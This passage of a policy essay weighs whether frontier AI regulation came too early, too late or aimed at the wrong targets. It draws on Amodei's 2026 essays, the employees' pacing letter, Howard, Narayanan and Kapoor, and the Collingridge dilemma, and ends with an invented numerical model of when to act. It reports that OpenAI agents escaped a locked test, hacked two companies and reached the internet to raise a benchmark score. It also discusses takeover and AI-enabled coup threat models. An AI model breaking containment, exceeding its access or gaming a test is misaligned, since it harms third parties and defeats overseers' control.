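That comparison depends on the 0.1%, which Green-Lowe assumed for the sake of the example. A rule that companies can satisfy with paperwork might not reduce the danger at all, and Brundage's description of SB 53 suggests that legislators do pass such rules. Green-Lowe's calculation shows that a law that reduced a huge risk even slightly would be worth its direct cost, but it doesn't show which laws would do so.

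Green-Lowe also replied directly to Leicht, who had warned that an early campaign prompts its opponents to organise. Green-Lowe thought opposition would appear whenever anyone introduced a serious bill. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, most of whom would have had their jobs without any safety movement. He argued that silence would also have hurt the movement, because people would have asked why advocates who feared a catastrophe had never proposed a law to prevent it. He added that advocates learn mainly through practice, so a movement that puts off campaigning until it is skilled may never start.

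The number of lobbyists is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that the companies could have fought a bill at any date, but start-ups, academics and open-source developers might not have joined them as readily in 2026 as they did against SB 1047.

Green-Lowe criticized some of what the movement had done. He wanted every bill to have sponsors from both parties, and he thought it careless to have pushed for Biden's executive order, which by its nature came from only one. In his view, the order reduced risk only slightly, because it could not stop a model release, and it made later laws harder to pass. One can therefore believe both that regulation was overdue and that its best-known early success was a mistake.

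Green-Lowe was also asking for money, urging donors to double or triple the budgets of existing advocacy groups, including his own. And in 2026 Mythos got Washington's attention more than any campaign did. Green-Lowe could answer that an alarming event leads to a law only if somebody has a bill ready, and that his group had written model legislation partly for such a moment. Leicht's advice to prepare for a second window is similar, except that Leicht would have prepared institutes.

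### Whether proof has to come first

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell challenged the standard by which early proposals had looked premature. The dispute is about what the law should be while the evidence is incomplete, and requiring strong proof before any regulation means having none in the meantime. They also pointed out that the available evidence is skewed, because companies decide what to disclose about their models and familiar harms leave more data than unprecedented ones. They noted that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel interests in the 1980s had used calls for better evidence to delay regulation.

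The tobacco comparison is only partly fair. The US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was disputing evidence that already existed. Advocates of AI regulation in 2023 were asking governments to act largely on forecasts, so opponents who called for proof could be right that it was missing, even if they did so in bad faith.

But Casper and his co-authors proposed a fairly modest remedy. They wanted the first rules to help people find and study the risks. This is close to the course Amodei says Anthropic chose, which was to make companies disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, and to use what the public learned to design narrower laws later. Such rules produce evidence, so someone who insists on evidence has good reason to support them.

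The complaint about lateness is most convincing on disclosure, because governments did not need proof of catastrophe before asking companies what their own tests had found, whatever the right date for licences. Biden's reporting duties did not last, and California enacted SB 53 only about six months before Mythos.

### What Amodei asked for, and when

Amodei's position is more complicated than "too early" or "too late". He says Anthropic spent the years before 2026 asking for measures that would keep options open: transparency laws, limits on exports of advanced chips, and data on AI's effect on jobs. He now says these measures were never enough but felt like all that was possible.

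In January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as saying that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", but he disliked the exaggerated, quasi-religious language of the earlier warnings. His requests had hardly changed. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* listed chip controls, safety research and transparency rules.

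By June he wanted compulsory testing and a government power to block releases. He also worried that policymakers' actions were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He didn't explain how he arrived at a year, so the figure is best read as an impression. He was worried because Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

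On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they had reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow down. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He was also alarmed that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors.

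His September plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company with an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek wider agreement, including with authoritarian states. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was outlining a law that would include limits on how fast AI could improve itself.

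Amodei went from requesting disclosure to requesting speed limits in ten months. A law based on his January position would have looked inadequate by the autumn, which supports both his claim that policy lags and his older fear that an early law would miss the real danger. His June plan centred on testing models before release, but the July attack came from inside a test. The September plan had evaluators look at training as well as finished models. If the head of a leading AI company could overlook a problem that became public a month later, legislators in 2023 would surely have overlooked some too, but waiting three years had not made such problems easy to foresee.

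Green-Lowe had made much the same point a year earlier. He argued that delay makes sense only if a lasting law will be easier to write later, or if an outdated law would do more harm than good. He expected AI to change faster and faster, so he didn't think waiting would make a lasting law easier to write. His group's model bill would have created an Office of Standards to update its technical thresholds. He may have underestimated the harm of outdated laws, because companies could waste scarce safety staff on obsolete requirements, and legislators who have passed one law may be slow to pass another.

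Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense", because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying them for such problems would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thought an extra year or two would be far more useful now. That is a reasonable argument against pausing AI development in 2023, but it applies less to hiring officials and training auditors, who could have started learning on weaker models.

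### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signatories included senior executives and came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

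The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the technical and political tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not call for a pause. They wanted the means to slow down to exist before anyone needed them, which is again the argument from lead time. The request was vague enough that people who disagreed about when to slow down could all sign it.

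In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier laws went further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called coordinated pacing likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe and urged the companies to work together. They evidently did not think their own laws were enough. Amodei also wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

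An earlier start might not have overcome the political resistance to slowing down. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leadership saw it as a "Cold War playbook". This kind of rivalry would also have been an obstacle in 2023. It is less of an obstacle to domestic audits or incident reports, which don't require an agreement with Beijing.

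### The companies' interest in the answer

Some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market flotation, and a company that calls its technology dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the technology is powerful. A limit on every company's pace could also protect whoever is ahead. But a government that can block releases is a real threat to a company that depends on releasing models. Zvi instead argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence and that its success encourages others to race.

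None of this refutes the argument from lead time, which Green-Lowe made without working for an AI developer. The conflict of interest matters more for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as claims about how much AI is already speeding up its own development. The evaluators Amodei proposed could check such claims, but in 2026 Anthropic was admitting them voluntarily, and no federal law required its competitors to admit them.

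## The view that it aimed at the wrong things

People who call the 2023 proposals premature and people who call them overdue mostly agree that governments should regulate frontier developers at some point. Other critics would have objected at any date because they think the proposals aimed at the wrong thing, though they disagree about what the right thing was. Some want the most powerful models to be open to everybody, some want better defences in hospitals, schools and power grids, and some want action on discrimination and wage theft. Some people inside the field also complain that it took up a few dramatic dangers and neglected the rest.

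### Howard's case for openness

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, attacked the white paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published the same month. He had begun by looking for weak points in the proposal and concluded that it could itself cause a disaster.

Howard wrote that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that of a computer or a pen. A regulator who demands a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. But people inside the company can still retrain the full model for any purpose and use it to build a better one, so their advantage grows. Everyone else who wants power then has a reason to steal the weights, to build their own model for the $100 million or so that he thought a leading one cost, or to get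 a position at one of the companies or in the government departments that make the decisions. He thought differences in power this large had historically led to violence and subjugation.

He also doubted that governments could enforce such rules. Volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model, and a government would have to monitor personal computers to stop them.

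In its strongest form, Howard's argument is that licensing does the most damage in the case it is meant for. If AI levels off, licensing is a nuisance that protects a few companies from competition, but if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing gives control of it to very few people. Howard preferred open models, which let many more people find flaws and build defences, and liability for those who misuse them. He would also have required operators to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would have secured dangerous equipment such as benchtop DNA printers.

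The dilemma barely covers models of middling power, which might help a small group kill many people without giving their owners power over others. Howard would leave these to ordinary liability law, but a court can do little about a pathogen that someone has already released. Mythos was a model of this kind, with hacking as the danger. If Anthropic had published the weights, attackers would have got them on the same day as defenders, before defenders had time to write and install fixes. Howard could answer that far more defenders would have had the model, including the many small organisations that got no early access.

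He also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked at least two companies. If the test counts as a use of the model, then a rule about use has to apply on the developer's own computers before any release, which is much of what the white paper proposed.

Howard's worry about who controls the strongest models looks better founded now than his account of the cause, because control was becoming concentrated without any licensing. No federal licence existed when Anthropic decided which companies could use Mythos, and the government didn't need one to put pressure on Anthropic. In Persuasion's interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball described a 2026 dispute over contract terms that restricted the use of Anthropic's model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous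 weapons. The Department of War cancelled the contract and declared the model a supply chain risk, a label that Washington usually reserves for firms such as Huawei. The dispute also suggests what an administration might do with the power to refuse a licence, and people who propose such a power need to address that risk.

### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, share Howard's dislike of licensing but expect slower change from AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies take decades to transform the world because businesses have to build products around them and workers have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working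 hours.

On this view, AI does good and harm when people use it, so most of the protection belongs at the point of use. The main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails an employee to steal a password. The criminal may ask a model to summarise someone's public profile and then to write a persuasive message. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model lacks the context to distinguish marketing from theft. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work no matter which model, or person, wrote the message.

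Anderljung and colleagues had made nearly the same observation in 2023, but they saw it as a reason to watch developers more closely, while Narayanan and Kapoor saw it as a reason to rely on something other than the model. Both inferences are reasonable, and which is better depends on the harm. Email filters already exist and improve every year, but nothing similar can stop a new biological virus once it is spreading. Laboratories and suppliers can, however, refuse to provide the materials to make one.

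Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, bans on open weights and controls on chip exports. They call these policies brittle, because a single leak or a cheaper training method can defeat them. If everyone has to rely on a few approved models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it everywhere, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Their alternative is resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. It includes better technical defences, a free press, expert officials, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and transparency from developers.

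The last few items were also in the 2023 white paper. The main disagreement is therefore over the paper's stronger measures, on which Narayanan and Kapoor deny that a compromise is possible. They admit that spreading powerful models widely, which they cautiously favour, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Concentrating the models in a few hands might reduce that danger but would worsen inequality and abuses of power. They also object on principle to restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs about AI that reasonable people can reject.

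They call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. The comparison supports studying a risk before spending a lot to prevent it. It also supports making developers disclose what they find, because outsiders cannot see inside an AI company the way astronomers could see the asteroid.

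An article on Lawfare gave the usual reply to proposals to regulate only how AI is used, which is that safeguards at one stage do not make checks at another pointless. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aeroplane before it flies, even though other rules cover pilots, maintenance, passengers and landing sites. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a general-purpose model, unlike an aeroplane, has no single purpose to test it against.

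Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position, and qualified it on one point, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had praised their essay but asked what would follow if it was wrong. They explained that they expected gradual effects on jobs because adoption is slow, but that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. In their view, the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

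They estimated that publicly available models trailed the best by a few months at most, so restrictions could gain no more time than that. But they now described voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild step that could help defenders prepare, if officials did it well. This is close to what happened with Mythos. A few months is too short for the slower biological defences that Leicht and Phillips-Robins described, so the case for investing in resilience first is much stronger there.

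The two also admitted that governments had done little to build resilience. Schools, hospitals and power grids remained poorly defended. Resilience needs money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. This is a practical weakness in their case, because if governments will not pay for better defences, the alternative to a partly effective restriction may be no defence at all. They answer that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is good advice but would take a long time to carry out.

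Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, has shifted more. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) said that their argument held even if AI could improve itself, and that any revision lay too far ahead for them to discuss usefully. In a July keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

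Their opponents expect that condition to fail. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, ending in models so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do no longer apply. The choice between defending the places where people use AI and controlling its development therefore depends partly on how fast one expects AI to advance.

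### Whether catastrophe crowded out present harms

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if AI is a normal technology, bias, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the press matter far more than catastrophe. Other critics rank the risks similarly but don't share their optimism. In the talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) rejected the label. The AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* argues that organisations consistently deploy AI in ways that worsen ordinary people's lives and give more power to the already powerful.

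Some of these critics add that warnings about the future do harm by taking attention from the present. *Focus on AI's real harms, not end-of-humanity hype*, a summary of an article in Scientific American, lists the real threat as discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. Critics repeated the complaint in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, told readers to treat the apocalyptic talk of AI executives as "a misdirection play". The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* objected that fear of machines disobeying people hides the harm they do when they obey, and cited reports that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Disconnect's *Bernie Sanders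 has AI policy all wrong* argued that predictions of mass unemployment likewise distract people from the ways employers already use AI against their workers.

These harms can be serious, but the legislative record gives little support to the claim that frontier regulation displaced work on them. The Nation (2024) reported that California legislators introduced more than 50 AI bills in 2024, the year of SB 1047, many of them about present risks. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, counted over 1,200 AI bills in the American states in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number. Almost 150 became law, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decisions to rogue AI, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were just two of them. In Congress, Senator Markey's *AI Accountability Agenda* includes bills on workers, children, civil rights and health care.

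A count of bills is a crude measure because it gives a symbolic bill the same weight as a sweeping one. It also cannot show what legislators would have passed if they had heard less about extinction. But if the frontier debate had strongly crowded out present harms, bills about those harms should have become scarcer as the debate grew, and the total number of bills rose too fast for a handful of frontier bills to account for the increase.

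The critics have better evidence about whom politicians and journalists listened to. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined a Senate subcommittee's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the industry has been "permitted to set the terms of debate", and reports the linguist Emily Bender's objection that the news treats insiders as the experts and puts critics in a "sceptics box". This evidence shows that companies had privileged access, but not that the advocates of frontier rules gave it to them. Executives who dominate a hearing can also neglect catastrophic risks as easily as they neglect harms such as wage theft.

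Audiences may find the future more interesting. Narayanan and Kapoor do not share the safety movement's fears, and they had written a book about harmful AI products already on the market. But when *AI as Normal Technology* became the most influential thing either had done, they announced that they would shift their focus from present effects to the medium term.

Attention to present harms also helped opponents of frontier rules. A letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 mentioned workplace displacement, and Senator Wiener, quoted in The New Republic, called their argument "bad-faith whataboutism". In August 2024 a writer in The Nation compared the argument to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does not deal with floods. Whatever the signatories' motives, a bill's failure to cover some harm is rarely a reason to defeat it, because legislators can write another bill to cover that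 harm.

Some advocates of frontier rules had said this from the start. Toner and Fist wrote that frontier regulation would address "only a small fraction" of the policy problems that AI poses, in a summary of workshops that two Washington think tanks, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security, held in the summer of 2023. Discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly come from less advanced systems, so policymakers who worked only on frontier AI would neglect them. Their point is a good answer to the claim that the rules excluded present harms, because state legislators did not work only on frontier AI. It is a weaker answer to complaints about publicity, because a small part of policy can still get most of the headlines.

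The politics around frontier rules posed a more serious threat to protections against present harms. The ten-year moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 targeted state AI laws in general, including those against deepfakes and biased decisions. What caused the backlash is a separate question, but if frontier bills helped provoke the moratorium, they nearly deprived people with no interest in extinction risk of those protections.

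CSET's reply is less effective against Howard's objection. He thought licences for frontier models would cause harm themselves, and a licence that covers only a few models is precisely what he feared. Toner and Fist took part of this seriously. They warned that powerful companies might capture the regulator, judged that required safety tests and licences were not ready, and recommended starting with a register through which developers would report their models to the government. A register gives no company a monopoly, and it avoids most of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism, since they also want more transparency. But the reply doesn't explain why restrictions would be the right way to prevent a cyberattack or a biological attack. Both fall within the small fraction, and Narayanan and Kapoor would rather address them with better defences.

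### How the list of dangers got shorter

Critics within the field say that advocates left some dangers out of the frontier agenda. Dafoe's 2018 list of dangers had included totalitarian rule and a slow erosion of values, but the main examples in the 2023 white paper did not include a government or company using AI to entrench itself, or a gradual loss of human influence.

Howard also thought the white paper had replaced outreach with control. He contrasted it with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 authors from 14 institutions, which had recommended learning from older fields such as computer security and bringing a wider range of people into the discussion. Miles Brundage, the report's lead author, was OpenAI's head of policy by 2023 and co-wrote the white paper. The contrast is a little unfair, since the white paper also proposed that civil society help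 write the standards, but licensing was very different from what the 2018 report recommended.

Two of Dafoe's concerns reappeared in 2025. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI gradually replaces that contribution, humans could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials whom leaders have always needed to seize power, and who may refuse to cooperate. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already distinguished a sudden AI takeover from an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller failures weaken political and economic institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited her distinction, though they doubt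 that accumulated failures would threaten human existence.

The return of these subjects shows that researchers had not abandoned them for good, but it does not show how far work on them had shrunk in between. Grant and hiring records would be better evidence of that than famous papers, because a subject can keep its funding even when the field's best-known proposal leaves it out. Green-Lowe's complaint that researchers far outnumbered advocates suggests that plenty of research continued in 2025, but it does not show what that research covered.

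Lawmakers' preferences explain some of the narrowing. Officials can picture a model helping someone make a weapon and can ask a company to test for that, but nobody knows how to test for the erosion of values. Legislators also took up many subjects the white paper didn't cover, though, and their preferences varied. By May 2026, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* found that Republican bills in Congress tended to regulate the development of models, while Democratic bills focused on how individuals used them.

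The turn to drafting rules probably had a larger effect. A research agenda can list every danger, but a rule has to define what it covers, what it requires and who enforces it. "Frontier AI Regulation" deliberately excludes specialised models, such as one that designs toxic compounds, on the grounds that narrower rules would suit them better. Its proposal also depended on governments adopting it and AI companies cooperating, and several of its authors worked at those companies. Neither group was likely to welcome a plan to stop governments or AI companies from seizing power. I infer this from their incentives, and I know of no evidence that anyone suppressed the subject.

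Any rule has to leave some dangers out, and advocates could have added the missing ones later. But the delay mattered, because the drafts of 2023 and 2024 shaped the laws that followed. A safety framework mainly covers what a model might do by itself or help an outsider do. It protects much less against the developer's own executives, or against a president who wants the model for surveillance. Audits and whistleblower protections, which the white paper did propose, would help somewhat.

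CSET's reply is least useful against the concern that a small group could use AI to seize power. Such a group would want the most capable models, probably before anyone else had them, so this danger falls within the small part of AI policy that frontier rules were supposed to cover. Discrimination in hiring, by contrast, can come from simple software, and other laws can deal with it.

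## The Collingridge dilemma and the cost of waiting

People argued about when to regulate new technologies long before anyone proposed to regulate frontier AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, gave the best-known account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it fairly easily but know too little about its harms to decide what to change. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

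Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car, an example Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today these effects are obvious but very hard to undo.

The difficulty is a lack of information early on and entrenchment later. Technologies become entrenched because they come to depend on each other, so changing one means changing many. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (written around 2016), Edward Parson stressed that entrenchment also happens because people who profit from a successful technology will defend it.

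Both sides of the debate over AI regulation can appeal to this dilemma. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan appealed to the information problem when it warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposing argument from entrenchment: by the time the harm is obvious, society may depend too heavily on the technology to change it. The dilemma explains why both worries are reasonable, but it can't settle which is greater in a particular case.

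### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge thought control was possible. He considered better forecasts impossible for a new technology, so he advised making decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only a little damage that they can soon repair.

According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technologies available and to prefer many small installations to a few huge ones. When nobody could tell what a mistake would cost to fix, he favoured the option with low fixed costs. From cases such as nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, he identified several warning signs: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He also thought competition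 between firms or countries made correction harder, because rivals focus on getting ahead with one approach and stop considering others. Frontier AI, which a few rival companies train in enormous data centres, has most of these features.

His test applies to laws as well as to technologies. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. A licensing agency is hard to abolish once a legislature has created it, which was Clark's worry about the policy ratchet. A duty to report test results is easy to repeal and wastes little if it proves pointless. By this test, the reporting duties in Biden's executive order were a sensible early measure, while requiring a licence to develop a model was much riskier. But rules that are easy to correct are often easy for opponents to abolish, as Trump showed with Biden's order.

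### The pacing problem

Lawyers have a related idea called the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. Larry Downes had put it more strongly in 2009, writing that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018).

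The pacing problem is about speed, whereas Collingridge was concerned with knowledge and power. Even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would not know what to put in it, and the car became entrenched even though legislators had decades to act. But when a technology moves fast, each problem makes the other worse, because lawmakers learn the facts that would justify a law shortly before the law is out of date.

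On 25 November 2022, China's internet regulator issued rules for "deep synthesis" services, including a duty to label synthetic content. OpenAI launched ChatGPT five days later. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, treats this as a warning against regulating first, since the rules soon proved inadequate and their terminology went out of use. But China's new rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after it issued the deep synthesis rules.

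An American example turned out worse. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, recalls the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. In 2013 the legal scholar Tim Wu was still calling for repairs to the Act, which he considered the worst law in technology. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that prescriptive rules can freeze early assumptions into law. The harm from a bad early law depends heavily on how soon somebody fixes it, and a divided Congress is likely to take longer than a Chinese ministry.

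### How serious the dilemma is

Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found the dilemma real but less disabling than its strongest versions suggest. Rich countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up later. They could do so partly because regulators can measure a new machine's pollution without fully understanding the machine.

Nuclear power was one of Collingridge's leading examples, yet Parson counts it as a success. He puts projected radiation deaths from Three Mile Island at zero. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and may eventually kill around 4,000 more, but he cites an estimate that American coal power caused 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. Engineers could not calculate a reactor's risks accurately, so they added several layers of protection. This was possible because there were few reactors, competent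 organisations ran them, and almost nobody opposed strict control in principle.

Air travel also became much safer. Eguiluz and colleagues estimate that an American or Canadian flight had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash in 1959, compared with about 1 in 29 million for American and European flights in recent years. They credit regulation with much of this, though better aircraft must account for some of it. But aviation authorities could learn from crashes because no single crash was a catastrophe for society. Parson makes the same reservation about the successes he cites, since regulation can catch up late only if nothing collapses suddenly and irreversibly in the meantime.

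Parson listed AI among the hard cases, because one name covers many different activities and a rule can easily cover too many or too few of them. Frontier AI is in some ways an easier case than AI as a whole. Before release, one of a few companies controls the model, so a government can supervise it much as it supervises a reactor. Once someone publishes the weights, the model is more like the gene-editing kits he saw on sale to hobbyists for about $200. With such kits, he thought, governments could either intervene earlier, during research, or hope for the best. So control is easiest before release, which is also when outsiders know least about the model.

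Other critics found fault with the remedy. Croy pointed out that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some forecast of the mistakes to come. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have estimated the cost of a system to monitor it either. He also thought it can be reasonable to give up some flexibility for speed when the need is urgent, as with finding a treatment for AIDS. He rejected the choice between knowing nothing and knowing too late, arguing that most technologies resemble earlier ones, so people can predict some of their effects. Where they know very little, he thought they should try several approaches at once.

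*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) notes that Collingridge never said exactly what "early" and "late" meant, and that applying his criteria strictly might stop new technologies altogether. Genus and Stirling see a tension between his preference for small steps and the need for large, rapid change on problems such as global warming. Small, reversible steps might not have been enough for AI either, if Amodei was right in September 2026 that AI companies had to slow down within months.

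Collingridge's own answer to the dilemma counts against rigid early laws as much as against rigid technologies. Many people nevertheless use the dilemma to argue for controlling technologies while they are young. In a passage quoted in the encyclopaedia entry *Collingridge dilemma*, Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, also reads it that way and dismisses it as a restatement of the pacing problem.

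### An invented example

A calculation, in which all the numbers are invented, helps to separate the disagreements. Suppose that without rules AI will cause an expected harm of 100 units. Rules passed now, while legislators know little, would prevent 30% of the harm and impose a burden of 5 units, for a net gain of 25. Better-informed rules passed later would prevent 60%, but only if the danger arrives after they are ready. If q is the chance that the danger arrives first, waiting is worth 60 × (1 − q). The two choices are equally good when q is about 0.58, and if q is 0.7, waiting is worth only 18.

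The gap between the early rules' 30% effect and the later rules' 60% effect reflects the information problem. The pacing problem raises q. Entrenchment makes the later rules less effective. If it cut their effect from 60% to 45%, acting early would be better whenever q was above 0.44.

A government can also build institutions while it waits, or pass an early law and improve it later. Suppose it spends 2 on institutions, such as a testing body with experienced staff, that let it write good rules sooner and so cut q from 0.7 to 0.4. Waiting is then worth 36, or 34 after subtracting the 2. An early law is also worth 34 with q still at 0.7, provided legislators are sure to improve it if time allows. It prevents 30 in harm for certain, has a 30% chance of preventing another 30, and costs 5. If the law provokes a backlash that halves the chance of improvement, its value falls to 29.5.

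That last figure is based on the assumption that the early law causes the backlash. Green-Lowe thought opponents would organise against any serious bill, whenever it came. If so, the backlash would also halve a waiting government's chance of getting its better rules in time, and the ranking would change.

| Choice, with q starting at 0.7 | No backlash | Backlash only after an early law | Backlash against any law |
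|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Early law, improved later if possible | 34 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Institutions first, law later | 34 | 34 | 16 |
| Institutions and an early law | 41 | 32 | 32 |

Leicht's advice to build institutions first is the best choice in the third column, though only slightly better than doing both. In the last column it is worth half as much as doing both. Leicht and Green-Lowe could therefore agree about when the danger will come and still disagree about what to do, because they have different views of what causes the opposition.

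They may also disagree about q. If q is only 0.2, waiting is worth 48, an early law that legislators are certain to improve is worth 49, and an early law that provokes a backlash is worth 37. So someone who expects the danger to come late has little reason to object to an early law unless they think it might provoke a backlash.

The example also assumes that the early law survives. Suppose q is 0.7 and nobody will ever improve the law. Waiting is then better if the law has more than about a 23% chance of disappearing, without a replacement, before the danger arrives. That chance is not far-fetched for an executive order, given that Biden's was revoked, though it may be for a statute. People who think the 2023 proposals aimed at the wrong things would also reject the 30% figure. Howard believed licences would create dangers of their own, so he might give an early licensing law a negative value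 whatever q was.

Collingridge would have disliked this exercise, because he denied that anyone could assign meaningful probabilities to the effects of a new technology. But his advice makes sense even when q is unknown, because an early law is much less risky if people can still correct it afterwards. In the example, an early law that legislators are sure to improve is never more than 5 worse than waiting and can be 25 better, while one that provokes the backlash can be 20 worse.

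### Rules designed to change

Several legal devices are meant to provide this kind of flexibility. One is the if-then commitment: if a test shows that a model has a particular dangerous ability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place before going further. The four levels of risk in the 2023 white paper worked like this, and so would the capability-based requirements that OpenAI called for in September 2026. People who disagree about q can support the same commitment. If the ability never appears, companies will have paid for little beyond the tests.

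But the commitment depends on the test that triggers it. Users may discover an ability only months after a model's release, as happened with GPT-3, so a duty that begins when someone notices the ability can begin too late. Somebody also has to choose the level that counts as dangerous, and reasonable people could disagree about whether o3's score on the virology questions should have triggered any duty.

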